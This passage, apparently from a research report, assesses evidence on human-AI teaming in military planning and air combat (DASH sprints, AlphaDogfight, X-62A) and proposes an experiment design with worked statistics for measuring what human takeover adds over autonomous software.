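| DASH 1 | Three times as many valid solutions | Machines |
| DASH 1 | Errors on par with people's | Machines |
| DASH 2 | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Machines |
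| DASH 2 | 30 times more options | Machines, against people alone |
| DASH 2 | Over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour | Machines, from each of two companies |
| DASH 2 | Ten courses of action in about 8 seconds | Machines |
| DASH 2 | Three courses of action in about 16 minutes | People alone |
| DASH 2 | Accuracy on par with people's | Machines |
| DASH 2 | About 70% valid, over 90% if the company had fixed one algorithm | One company's machine; the higher figure is hypothetical |
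| DASH 3 | Courses of action in under a minute, up to 90% faster | Machines, against people alone |
| DASH 3 | 97% viable and tactically valid | The best machine |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes, 48% viable and tactically valid | People alone |

Only the seven-fold figure describes people and software working together. The Air Force has not published, for any of the three sprints, how often crews made a valid choice with the tools' help. The airport study also doesn't report a success rate for its hybrid arm.

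The seven-fold figure has the same order problem as the airport study, because the crews worked without the tools first. Practice is unlikely to explain all of such a large drop in decision time, but it could explain part of it. A shorter decision time also doesn't show that the decisions were better.

### What a count of options can hide

By Claude's figures for DASH 2, the software took 8 seconds and the unaided process took 16 minutes, which makes the software 120 times faster in elapsed time. Breaking Defense divided each time by the number of options and got a 400-fold difference. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster, and a battle manager there put the unaided process at about 10 minutes instead of 16. These figures may describe different tools or different parts of the task, but a reader can't choose between them without the underlying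 data.

The 30-fold increase in options may depend heavily on two companies, which each produced about 300 solutions per problem (6,000 divided by 20). If the other five tools produced ten per problem and the crews produced three, as in Claude's example, the seven tools would average 93 options, or 31 times as many as the crews. This is only a guess at how the numbers fit together, but most of the tools could have offered about three times as many options as the crews while the average across all seven was still about 30 times as many.

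Reading 300 options at five seconds each would take a battle manager 25 minutes, longer than the crews needed to write their own. Ranking the options solves this problem because the manager can read just the first few, but the quality of those few then matters much more than the length of the list.

The count is also easy to inflate, for example by proposing the same strike again with a slightly later start. The Air Force hasn't published a rule for when two options count as different. The published figures leave out destroyed targets and lost aircraft, so they measure output rather than mission success.

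A longer list can still help. Ohlund argues that having many courses of action keeps choices open as a battle develops. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needs to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without risking an aircraft. Researchers could measure this benefit by counting how often crews choose a plan they had not thought of, and how often it works better than their own.

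### Who decides that a plan is valid

The official account of DASH 2 puts the software's accuracy on par with people's, while Claude warned that some of its plans would not work. Both can be true, since people make mistakes too. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A tool that ignores cloud may recommend the same unsuitable weapon in fifty different plans, and a battle manager won't find the problem by comparing them with each other.

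The claim that one algorithm fix would have raised validity from 70% to over 90% needs to be tested on new problems. Programmers who have seen which answers were wrong can usually find a change that corrects them, but that change may not work as well on other problems.

In DASH 3, the gap between 97% and 48% is large enough to suggest that the best tool had a real advantage on those problems. But it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, and choosing the best result afterwards favours the machines even if all the tools are equally good. For example, if seven tools each had a true validity rate of 70% and judges checked 20 plans from each, the best would score about 83% on average by luck alone. Luck of that size wouldn't produce 97%, but the average across all the tools would be a fairer comparison with the human figure.

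Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The Air Force deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them an hour for problems outside their normal training. One junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. The operators normally use classified networks and real performance data, but here they had unclassified substitutes.

People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages that included spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics. People often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the 97% tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. Much of that tool's success may therefore come from human work done before timing began.

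The meaning of "valid" also depends on the judges. If they checked each plan against the briefing's statistics, they were partly testing memory, which favours software. If they were experienced commanders deciding whether to approve each plan, they might have penalised unfamiliar ideas, which could favour people. The Air Force has not said who the judges were, what rule they applied, or whether they knew which plans came from software. At least two judges should rate each plan without knowing its source, and researchers should report how often the judges agree.

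A crew proposes several plans but carries out only one, so a 48% validity rate doesn't mean that the crews would have failed half the time. If a crew writes three plans and each has an independent 48% chance of being valid, at least one will be valid 86% of the time. A crew that can recognise its best plan would do much better than its average plan suggests.

The software's 97% figure may overstate how often a finished plan would work. Breaking Defense reports that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps, with an independent 97% chance of getting each one right, 67% of plans would be free of errors. Once the Air Force publishes the data, the May 2026 experiment, with its three linked tools, could show how errors build up.

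### The speed of a team

A crew has to read the software's proposals, check them and choose one. Suppose this takes two minutes after the software has spent eight seconds generating its list. The crew needs 128 seconds in total, 7.5 times faster than 16 minutes. Software ten times as fast would save only about seven seconds, while a clearer display that halved the crew's two minutes would save a minute.

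Crews may also have to finish the software's plan. A US participant in DASH 3 told Henley that some of the software's outputs were "80% solutions" and a good starting point. The team's score should include the time spent completing such a plan. It isn't clear whether the published times include any of this work. Ohlund says the DASH 3 tools took under a minute, which would be about 95% less than the crews' 19 minutes, but he also describes them as up to 90% faster.

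Checking the AI's plans could easily become the slowest part of planning as tools improve. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors take more expertise to catch, and a crew looking for an unsuitable sensor in a complicated plan may need nearly as long as it would to write a simpler one. A crew that skips the check will plan very quickly, but its plans will be only as good as the software's.

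To find out what the crew adds, the Air Force could have the same judges rate the software's top-ranked plan and the plan the crew chose. Suppose the top-ranked plan is valid for 70 problems out of 100. If the crew replaces 15 of the 30 invalid plans with valid ones, and 3 of the 70 valid plans with invalid ones, the team has 82 valid plans, 12 more than the software alone. The gain over autonomy for missions is calculated the same way. The sprints may already have recorded the choices needed for this calculation.

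The results would still be hard to assess because the Air Force has not published how many battle managers or crews took part in each condition or how much their results varied. In DASH 1, the same battle managers worked without the tools and then with them. The Air Force has also not said whether everyone in DASH 2 and DASH 3 worked under both conditions, or whether it balanced the order of the conditions. For DASH 2, it is also unclear how independent the tools were of the people testing them. DefenseScoop reports that programmers often sat beside the battle managers, and that airmen guided some companies through the simulation to give them more context.

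### Choosing a plan and interrupting a flight

In the sprints, the software proposed a plan and a person decided whether to use it, which is advice rather than takeover. The person could reject a bad plan before it did any damage, but a drone under software control is already carrying out its plan, so an error takes effect unless the operator notices it in time.

Some findings should still apply to drone operators. An operator can overlook an unsuitable sensor or route as easily on a drone's display as in a list of plans, and usually has less time to notice it. People who forget parts of a 20-page briefing under pressure will probably also forget some of the limits on when a drone may fly or attack, so software that tracks those limits could help them. The 97% tool relied on carefully prepared data, and software that works well on such data in a drone simulator may fail more often when the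 data comes from real sensors.

The speed figures do not apply to human takeover of a drone. Software that flies a drone already chooses its next move within a fraction of a second, and no operator spends 16 minutes on a takeover. Planning tools might save time on goal-setting before launch, when someone chooses the search area or assigns targets.

The validity figures also can't show how useful takeover would be, because that depends on whether a person can tell the software's bad choices from its good ones. Suppose a tool is right 97% of the time, and an operator checking 100 of its plans rejects all three bad ones but also 5% of the good ones, or about five plans. Those wrong rejections do little harm in planning, since the next plan on the list is probably valid too. In flight, each wrong rejection interrupts a mission that was going well, and some of those missions will fail as a result.

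## Air combat from the simulator to the aircraft

The planning sprints took place only in simulation. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has tested AI that flies the aircraft, first in simulated dogfights (close-range air battles) and then in a real fighter jet. Comparing the two stages helps show how much a result can depend on the simulator's rules.

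### Five fights against an F-16 pilot

For its AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA chose eight teams to build AI agents that could fight in a simulated F-16. On 20 August 2020, the winning agent, Heron Systems' Falco, fought a pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 flying hours and had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) report in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that each of the five fights began with neither side at an advantage, and that Falco won all five.

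Luck is unlikely to explain the AI's 5–0 win, since equal opponents would produce that result only once in 32 matches. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's second-place agent, which also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0. But these ten fights involved very few pilots, perhaps only one.

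Pope and colleagues also set out the simulator's rules. Fifty times a second, an agent could read the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft and send new commands to the controls. The gun had no bullets or trigger. An aircraft took damage whenever it was 500 to 3,000 feet from its opponent and within one degree of where the opponent's nose pointed:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

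The rate was 1 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or it flew below 1,000 feet, a floor pilots call the hard deck. A fight still undecided after 300 seconds was a draw.

Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and saw the fight through a virtual-reality headset. DeMay and colleagues wanted the headset to give him the same information as the AI, Falco. It displayed the distance to the other aircraft, the closing speed and both sides' health, and it drew the enemy aircraft larger than its true size. Banger knew much more than a pilot in combat would, but he had to find each number on a display while flying, whereas Falco received them all directly.

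| Condition | Whom it favoured | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Exact data on both aircraft | AI | It could aim precisely without searching or estimating |
| A gun that fired by itself | AI | Holding a steady aim was enough |
| No safety distance or limit on gun angles | AI | The pilot had trained to respect both |
| No g-forces | Mostly the pilot | Hard turns did not strain his body |
| Learning during the match | Pilot | He could change tactics, but the AI could not |

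Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast, said that perfect information about both aircraft is never available in real operations (Aviation Today, 2020). That information mattered a great deal here because the damage cone is only about 70 feet across at 2,000 feet.

The safety rules are harder to assess. In training, F-16 pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots from certain head-on angles. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reports that both aircraft routinely broke these limits in the trials. Banger said he might not be comfortable flying so close or taking such a shot, and that the AI could exploit this. The limits would not apply in a war, so some of that advantage was real. Enforcing them in the simulator would have tested who fights better under training rules instead.

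Reaction speed probably mattered less than some reports suggested. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes the AI as making adjustments at a "nanosecond level". But Heron's lead developer told Aviation Week that Falco changed its commands only about ten times a second, and credited its accurate aim to smooth control. Falco also stayed within the g-limits of a real F-16.

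Banger lasted longer in each successive fight. In the fifth, he took Falco down towards the hard deck. This was sensible because Heron's earlier agents had flown through it in almost half of defensive situations, but Heron had since fixed that weakness through training. The match took about ten minutes, so he had little time to look for another weakness.

We also can't learn from the match what a person adds to the software, because the two fought each other. Measuring that would require Banger alone, Falco alone, and Falco with Banger able to take over to each fight the same opponents. DeMay and colleagues already had several opponents available, from an agent that flew straight and level to one that had learned to fight on its own.

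### The X-62A and its safety pilots

Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme at DARPA, told Fortune (2020) that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone", so the next stage used a real aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers loaded their agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022.

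In those first flights, the opponents and weapons were still simulated. Airforce Technology reports that Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, Javorsek's successor, said the teams had no major problems but found "some differences" from the simulation results. He did not say what they were.

In 2023, the X-62A flew against F-16s with human pilots. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. This count doesn't separate corrections to things the simulator got wrong from additions the team had always planned.

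Some differences come from the safety precautions. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Under the formula from the 2020 trials, an attacker at that distance does only 40% of the damage it would do at 500 feet. *Autonomy for the World*, an account by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, gives a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, ten times the minimum in the simulation. An agent that won in 2020 by passing very close to its opponent or fighting at low altitude would have needed other tactics in the real aircraft.

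*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) points out that the AI in the X-62A received its opponent's data directly instead of working it out from sensors, and that the tests did not include uncooperative opponents. The flights therefore tested the AI's control of a real aircraft, but still gave it one of its largest advantages from the simulator, position data that a real enemy would not share.

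Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI at any time, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about safety, but it doesn't show how well the AI fought, because the pilots were there to prevent accidents and had no reason to step in if the AI was losing safely. Kohler also doesn't report who won the fights, so there is no score for the AI alone to compare with a takeover.

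Even as a safety record, the absence of interventions leaves room for doubt. If all 21 flights included dogfights and the AI had a 13% chance of needing to be switched off on each flight, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no interventions. The AI's software also changed between the first and last flights, which makes the record harder to interpret.

Researchers can learn more about an intervention by provoking it, as the pilot did in the barrier-function tests on the same aircraft. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 planned test points in those tests. The method would also work for takeover. A team could schedule AI failures at a safe height, without telling the safety pilot when they would happen, and measure how often and how quickly the pilot responded.

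### Directing uncrewed aircraft in 2026

The US military is now also testing uncrewed aircraft that a pilot directs from another aircraft. It calls them Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In January 2026, Fletcher reported in *Military Times* that Navy pilots in simulated F-35s had used touchscreen tablets to direct several of them at once. The pilots and the uncrewed aircraft attacked targets with simulated missiles in the Joint Simulation Environment, a military facility in Maryland.

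In October, an F-22 pilot directed one such aircraft, a YFQ-44A, in real flight. According to ExecutiveGov, the pilot sent broad orders, and the software on board turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot was mostly setting goals. The Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres, the tasks or the details of the software, according to Airforce Technology, so it is unclear whether any of the orders amounted to takeover.

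Both events were demonstrations. The published accounts give no success rates and don't compare the results with those of uncrewed aircraft operating alone or of people making all the decisions. The demonstrations are evidence that a pilot can direct these aircraft, but not that doing so improves the mission. The Joint Simulation Environment would be a good place to test this, because researchers there could repeat a mission under each form of control. The answer would have practical consequences, since the Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready aircraft of this kind by 2032.

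*Loyal Wingman Assessment* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2024) proposes a narrower study in Brazil, in which military pilots would fly alongside an autonomous wingman in a simulator. The researchers would measure how smoothly the wingman moves, how close it comes and how often it risks a collision, then check whether these measures match the pilots' ratings of naturalness and comfort. They would also score how well the team defends a location. The plan includes no trials of the wingman fighting alone, so the study could show whether pilots like the wingman but not what the pilots contribute.

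### How simplifications change the measured gain

A simulator can favour the AI in a dogfight and still exaggerate how much a person would add by taking over. That gain depends on how often the software fails when flying alone, how many of those failures people would recover, and how many of its successes they would turn into failures. Each simplification in the simulator affects these three rates differently.

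| Simplification | Measured gain is usually | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensing | Too low | The software makes fewer mistakes for people to correct |
| Perfect communication | Too high | A remote operator needs the radio link, but software on board does not |
| No delay | Too high | People see problems and act on them sooner than they could in flight |
| Few possible actions | Too low | People can't use options that the software lacks |
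| Scripted opponent | Too low | The software has already learned the opponent's habits |
| No physical danger | Too high for a pilot on board | Fear and g-forces do not impair the takeover |
| Ability to pause | Too high | People get extra time to think |

A simulator that gives the agent perfect sensing hides many failures that happen in real aircraft. For example, a radar warning receiver can report threats that don't exist, an infrared camera can lose an aircraft against a low-contrast sky, and navigation without GPS can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more, which is about 800 feet in ten minutes. An agent that aimed by comparing its own coordinates with its opponent's could then miss badly, because at a range of 3,000 feet the edge of the damage cone is only 52 feet from its centre. A person could correct such a failure only with another source of information, such as a window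 or a second camera. If the operator's map has the same error, better sensing in the simulator may not lower the measured gain from human takeover at all.

Delay matters most when things happen fast. Kohler gives a speed of 1,200 miles an hour for the X-62A's nose-to-nose passes. If that was the closing speed, the gap shrank by 1,760 feet every second. If a remote operator's picture arrived half a second late and the command took another half second to reach the aircraft, the two aircraft would be 1,760 feet closer before any correction began. An experienced safety pilot on board would not face this delay, so leaving it out exaggerates the value of remote takeover in particular.

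Limiting the available actions can also prevent human error. In the airport simulator, operators could only set or delete waypoints, so they could not stall an aircraft. Usually, though, such limits put people at a disadvantage more than they protect them. A dogfight with guns alone is close to the best case for software. Banger could not fire a missile or call in another aircraft, and DARPA expects to need people for those kinds of decisions.

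With a scripted opponent, the measured gain from human takeover depends heavily on whether the software or the operator has practised against the script. Software that has trained against it will rarely fail, so a person can add little. But operators also learn scripts, and after thirty missions one may take over successfully because the intruder always turns left. If the software never trained against that opponent, the measured gain could be too high. An opponent who adapts could also wait for the handover and attack then, which a scripted one would never do.

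A pilot on board a real jet might have to take over in the middle of a hard turn, and g-forces would probably make them do it less well than someone in a simulator. Remote operators do not face g-forces in either case. The lack of danger in a simulator has the least predictable effect. Because no real aircraft is at risk, operators may let a fight continue out of curiosity when they should step in, or take over just to try the controls. Both habits would make the measured gain from takeover too low.

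Pausing helps only the person, as in the airport simulator, so an experiment on takeover should normally not allow it.

These errors can cancel out. In the earlier example, strong software wins 90 missions in 100 alone and gains 1.4 from an operator who recovers half of its failures and loses 4% of its successes. With realistic sensors, the software might win only 75, and the operator would add 9.5 at the same rates. If a realistic delay then let the operator recover only a fifth of failures, the gain would fall to 2. The simulator's figure of 1.4 would look accurate, although the simulator had exaggerated both the software's success and the operator's skill. A designer who fixed the delay on the real aircraft would get a much larger improvement than the simulator predicted.

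### Adding delay and noise

The easiest check is to rerun the same missions in a less perfect simulator, delaying the operator's picture and commands by 0.25, 0.5 and 1 second, and report the delay at which the gain disappears. A gain that holds only for delays below 0.2 seconds is of little use to an operator whose radio link has a longer delay.

Researchers should add sensor noise to every arm, including to the operator's display, and let the developers train the software on noisy data first. Without that training, the software will fail more often than the version anyone would install, and takeover will look more valuable than it is. The autonomous arm takes little effort to run, so researchers can test it at hundreds of noise levels and ask people to fly only at the few where the software's success rate changes most.

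### Unseen opponents

Falco trained against 102 AI agents, and Lockheed Martin's agent trained against thirty and against itself. Varied opponents help, but the software still needs to be tested against opponents that weren't in its training. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) cites research by Walsh and colleagues which found that AI agents regularly exploit the fixed rules of games.

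The results of Pope and colleagues suggest that the choice of opponent can change which agent looks better. They tested successive versions of their agent in 100 fights against each of three opponents. Against an aggressive opponent, the version they entered in the trials had 49 more wins than losses, and a later version had 36 more. Against a conservative opponent, the entered version had 36 more wins than losses, and the later version had 43 more. A researcher who used only one of these opponents could have picked either version as the better autonomous arm, depending on the opponent. The gaps are small enough that chance may have contributed, which is another reason to use more opponents and more fights.

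In a takeover study, researchers should keep a few opponents out of both the software's training and the participants' practice. At least one should be a person, who can respond to a takeover as it happens. Researchers should report the gain from takeover separately for familiar and unfamiliar opponents. If takeover adds no wins against familiar opponents but ten per 100 fights against unfamiliar ones, a combined average would hide the main reason for having an operator.

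### A second simulator

Software can learn to exploit a quirk in one simulator's physics, just as it can learn an opponent's habits. Moving the software to a simulator with different physics would expose this. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained agents with JSBSim, the open-source flight model also used in the AlphaDogfight Trials, and linked them to VR-Forces, a commercial simulator in which people can fly with or against them. This link could help expose such quirks. The team has not reported results with people.

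The link between JSBSim and VR-Forces can work in two ways. JSBSim can continue to calculate the agent's movements and send only its position to VR-Forces, or the agent can send its commands and let VR-Forces calculate the movements. Only the second checks the flight model, because in the first the agent still flies with the model it trained on, even if the scenery and opponents are new.

Using a different computer can change the outcome of a fight. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. Over a fight with fifty decisions a second, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. They reduced the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. The same problem can affect studies that rerun a mission to find out what would have happened without a takeover. Researchers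 should first replay the mission with the takeover included and check that they get the original result. If they don't, using the same seed is not enough to show what the person changed.

### A small flight test

A flight test can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a drone that learned in simulation to intercept another aircraft. The researchers trained it on position data that arrived 40 to 50 times a second, but earlier flight tests had supplied only 10 to 20 updates a second. In real flight, the drone passed through the target's position and sometimes turned sharply to find it again. The simulation did not show this manoeuvre because each engagement ended at interception.

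At first, the researchers couldn't tell whether an attempt failed because the drone flew poorly or because it lost sight of its target. They solved this by replacing the target with a virtual one, whose position the software received directly. The drone flew six engagements against a stationary virtual target and eight against a moving one, and the researchers concluded that the flying skills had transferred from the simulator. They suspected that a bad position estimate caused one oddity, but couldn't confirm it because they hadn't recorded the estimates on that flight.

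A virtual opponent would also make takeover safer to test in the air. The aircraft, radio link and operator would be real, but a bad takeover could not cause a collision with the opponent. Once this worked, the team could switch to a real opponent and see how much the software's performance had depended on perfect sensing.

No affordable number of flights will measure the gain precisely. With 21 flights, about as many as the X-62A team made, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 21 percentage points either way. Flights are more useful for checking the simulator's assumptions: how long commands take to arrive, how large the sensor errors are, how often the link drops and how quickly the aircraft responds. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory gives the same reason for flying the X-62A, to check the difference between the simulator and live flight.

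Researchers can then put the measured values into the simulator and run all the arms again. Suppose takeover adds eight wins in 100 when commands are instant, but the typical delay measured in flight is 0.7 seconds, and takeover with that delay reduces wins by two in 100. The operator should then not have the option to take over that aircraft remotely until the link is faster.

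## How the studies compare, and a design that isolates the value of takeover

An experiment can report a gain over autonomy only if it scores an autonomous arm and a hybrid arm on comparable missions. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance*, for example, had an operator on board in every mission. The main experiments compare as follows:

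| Study | Arms | Who could start a takeover | Participants | Main measure | Gain over autonomy reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues, airport defence | All three | Person | 11 | Missions won | No, hybrid score missing |
| Hunt and colleagues, casualty search | Autonomous, hybrid | Person | Not stated | Correct classifications per minute | No, both scores missing |
| Abioye and colleagues, casualty pictures | Hybrid, with two kinds of picture | Person | 120 | Speed and accuracy | No autonomous arm |
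| Gundappa and colleagues, spoken requests | Take-over requests only | System | 400 | Correct choices | No autonomous arm |
| Andersson and Othman, ground vehicle | Autonomous, hybrid | Person, after a request | 33 | Ratings and choices | No, videos ended at the choice |
| Paul and colleagues, fighter mission | Human-only, two with software help | Nobody; pilots handed control to the software | Not stated | Mission performance | No autonomous arm |
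| Agbeyibor and colleagues, ship search | Hybrid, with four automated pilots | Person | 27 | Damage and time | No autonomous arm |
| *Teammates Instead of Tools*, surveillance | Manual labelling, three levels of help | Nobody | 41 | Targets identified | No autonomous arm |
| Bowers and colleagues, AI teammate | Hybrid, after three kinds of preparation | Person | 60 | Score per round | No autonomous arm |
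| Dulchinos and colleagues, wildfire | Hybrid, with and without an assistant | Person | 10 | Response time | No autonomous arm |
| Duke University, damaged building | Human-only, by joystick or waypoint | Nobody | 36 planned | Task completion | No autonomous arm |
| US Air Force, planning sprints | People, software, and both together | Nobody; crews chose among plans | Not published | Speed and validity | No, only speed for teams |
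| DARPA, simulated dogfights | A pilot against software | Nobody | 1 in the final match | Fights won | No hybrid arm |

None of the thirteen studies reports a gain over autonomy alone. Eight had no autonomous arm, although that arm is the easiest to run because it needs no participants. The other five lacked a usable mission score for people and software together. Most of the researchers had other questions, such as which display works best, and didn't need this comparison. The largest samples, of 120 and 400 people, came from online tasks in which nobody had to fly an aircraft out of danger.

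Researchers could measure the gain in simulators they already have. The airport simulator is a good candidate because it offers all three forms of control and its missions are short. Participants flew 30 to 40 missions in 30 to 40 minutes.

### One version of the software and one set of missions

Researchers should first freeze the software so that it learns nothing during the experiment, and turn off any random choices it makes only for training. The agent in the airport simulator chose all its turns at random when training began and still chose 5% of them at random later, but Islam and colleagues switched this off for test missions.

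The hybrid arm needs exactly the same copy of the software as the autonomous arm. Training the same kind of agent again can produce a better or worse one. Islam and colleagues report a success rate of 85%, plus or minus 10 points, for one of their agents. If the autonomous arm used a copy that wins 80% of missions and participants worked with one that wins 90%, takeover would appear to add ten points even if nobody touched the controls. Researchers can repeat the experiment with a second frozen version to see how the gain depends on software quality.

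All three arms should then fly missions generated from the same random seeds. A mission in which the intruder starts on an awkward side of the airport may be hard for everyone, but it can't favour one arm if all three fly it. Some simulators make this easy. HARIS, the casualty-search simulator, keeps each scenario in a file that lists the drones, targets and hazards, and Hunt and colleagues can change the form of control without restarting the simulator.

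Using the same seed does not always give both arms the same luck, because a simulator usually draws its random numbers from one long sequence. It draws one every second to determine whether the airport radar misses the intruder. Islam and colleagues also describe a chance that a drone destroys itself when it fires an electromagnetic pulse, which requires another draw. If a takeover makes a drone fire earlier, the pulse uses up a number that the next radar check would have used, and every later radar check gets a different number than it would in the other arm.

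Giving each source of chance its own sequence of random numbers fixes this. The radar check at second 40 then always uses the fortieth radar number, whatever the drones have done. Running the autonomous arm twice on the same seeds will show whether the fix works, because every mission should end the same way both times. If 8 missions out of 200 end differently, a hybrid arm would appear to turn a few failures into successes and a few successes into failures even if nobody intervened.

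Researchers should pick the seeds at random rather than select missions that are hard for the software. If the software fails every mission in the set, a human takeover can turn some failures into successes without any risk of the reverse, so even a careless operator will seem to help.

### Nobody flies the same mission twice

Participants may remember where an intruder came from, so the same person shouldn't fly a seed in both the human-only and hybrid arms. Two people can share a set of seeds instead, with each flying in the hybrid arm the missions that the other flies in the human-only arm. For four people, the schedule looks like this:

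| Participant | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hybrid, seeds 1–30 | Human-only, seeds 31–60 |
| B | Hybrid, seeds 31–60 | Human-only, seeds 1–30 |
| C | Human-only, seeds 61–90 | Hybrid, seeds 91–120 |
| D | Human-only, seeds 91–120 | Hybrid, seeds 61–90 |

The next four participants get 120 new seeds. Each seed has one hybrid mission and one human-only mission, and the software also flies it alone. Half of the participants start with hybrid control and half with human-only control, which balances the effects of practice and fatigue.

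In the wildfire simulation, Dulchinos and colleagues trained participants for about an hour before their first pair of missions and about half an hour before the second, when they needed to learn only what was new. This is sensible when the order is balanced, but in a takeover study participants should practise both forms of control equally before the first scored mission. Otherwise, those who start with the hybrid arm will have to take over before they have learned to steer.

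Participants shouldn't find out how the software did on a mission until the experiment is over. HARIS users could compare their score with the swarm's, which suits a public demonstration. In an experiment, participants may stop intervening just after losing to the software, or intervene too often just after beating it.

### Decisions before the first mission

Researchers should name one number, such as missions won, as the main measure before they collect any data. If it combines speed with accuracy, they should also set the weights beforehand.

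Paul and colleagues list seven behavioural measures, three questionnaires and four kinds of body sensor for the fighter missions. If researchers tested 14 independent measures at the usual 0.05 threshold and takeover affected none of them, they would have a 51% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Researchers can use secondary measures to help explain a gain, but they shouldn't use them to decide whether there was one.

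The design should also fix the statistical test in advance. To analyse how many waypoints operators set in the ship search, Agbeyibor and colleagues compared four statistical models and kept the one that fitted best. That is a reasonable way to choose a model, but the p-value was just above 0.05, so another model might have given a significant result.

If the simulator crashes, researchers should drop that seed from all three arms. They should keep every mission that ended normally, including defeats and the completed missions of people who leave early.

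Studies should also report participant numbers consistently. Agbeyibor and colleagues write that 30 people completed the ship search and that they discarded three incomplete records. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews for Intelligence, Surveillance*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes the same experiment but gives the number recruited as 28. The difference hardly matters for their conclusions, but a reader can't tell how many people dropped out or why.

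### A log of every command

A log of mouse clicks shows what the operator asked for, but it doesn't always show whether the operator or the software was flying. The simulator should record every command with its time, aircraft and sender, and every change of control with its cause. In the airport simulator, for instance, an analyst needs to know whether control returned to the software because a drone had reached its last waypoint or because the operator had deleted that waypoint.

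The log should also record when the aircraft starts to follow a command. Agbeyibor and colleagues report that participants in the ship search complained about the automated pilot's slow response to their inputs. Without the times of both the command and the response, an analyst can't distinguish an operator who acted promptly in a slow aircraft from one who acted late.

Commands that people consider but don't send can also be informative. Dulchinos and colleagues recorded separately when a pilot previewed a response to a fault and when the pilot executed it. Someone who previews the right response and then cancels it has noticed the problem, so more training in spotting faults wouldn't help them much.

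Researchers should also record what the software would have done while the person was flying. If the software controller in the airport simulator kept calculating in the background, they could use the log to check whether the person had overruled it. Some takeovers would repeat the turn that the software was about to make.

### A worked example with 200 missions

Suppose the software flies 200 seeds alone and wins 160. In the hybrid arm, people recover 18 of its 40 failures and lose 6 of its 160 successes:

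| | Hybrid wins | Hybrid loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone wins | 154 | 6 | 160 |
| Software alone loses | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

The hybrid arm wins 172 missions, or 86%, against 80% for the software alone:

gain over autonomy = (18 − 6) ÷ 200 = 6 percentage points

The software alone failed to win 40 missions, so the hybrid arm's 12 additional wins were 30% of the possible improvement. This percentage is useful for comparing versions of the software, because the same gain of six percentage points would be 60% of the possible improvement if the software won 90% of missions alone.

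The gain could still be luck. McNemar's test, which suits paired results like these, ignores the 176 missions that ended the same way in both arms and looks only at the 24 that didn't. If takeover made no difference, each of those would be equally likely to be a recovered failure or a lost success, so the expected split would be 12 and 12. The test measures how far the actual split is from that:

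statistic = (18 − 6)² ÷ (18 + 6) = 144 ÷ 24 = 6.0

A value of 6.0 corresponds to p ≈ 0.014, but this is an approximation that works best with more than 24 differing missions. The exact calculation gives p ≈ 0.023, the probability of getting at least 18 heads or at least 18 tails in 24 fair coin tosses. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1.3 to 10.7 points, so the option to take over probably helps, but the gain could be small.

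If researchers analysed the same totals as if the two arms had flown unrelated missions, they would get p ≈ 0.11 and might conclude that takeover had no effect. Pairing the missions also lets them count how many failures takeover recovered and how many successes it lost. A hybrid arm that recovered 38 failures and lost 26 successes would have the same total of 172 wins, but its operators would be interfering with successful missions far more often and would have much more to gain from learning when to leave the software alone.

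The human-only arm completes the comparison. The hybrid arm would show complementarity if people alone won 128 of the 200 missions (64%, the human score in the harder airport scenario), but not if they won 180.

### How many missions and how many people

With 200 seeds and these rates, an experiment would detect the six-point gain only about 69% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which they call 80% power. If the two arms flew unrelated missions, they would need:

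missions per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.86 × 0.14 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 611

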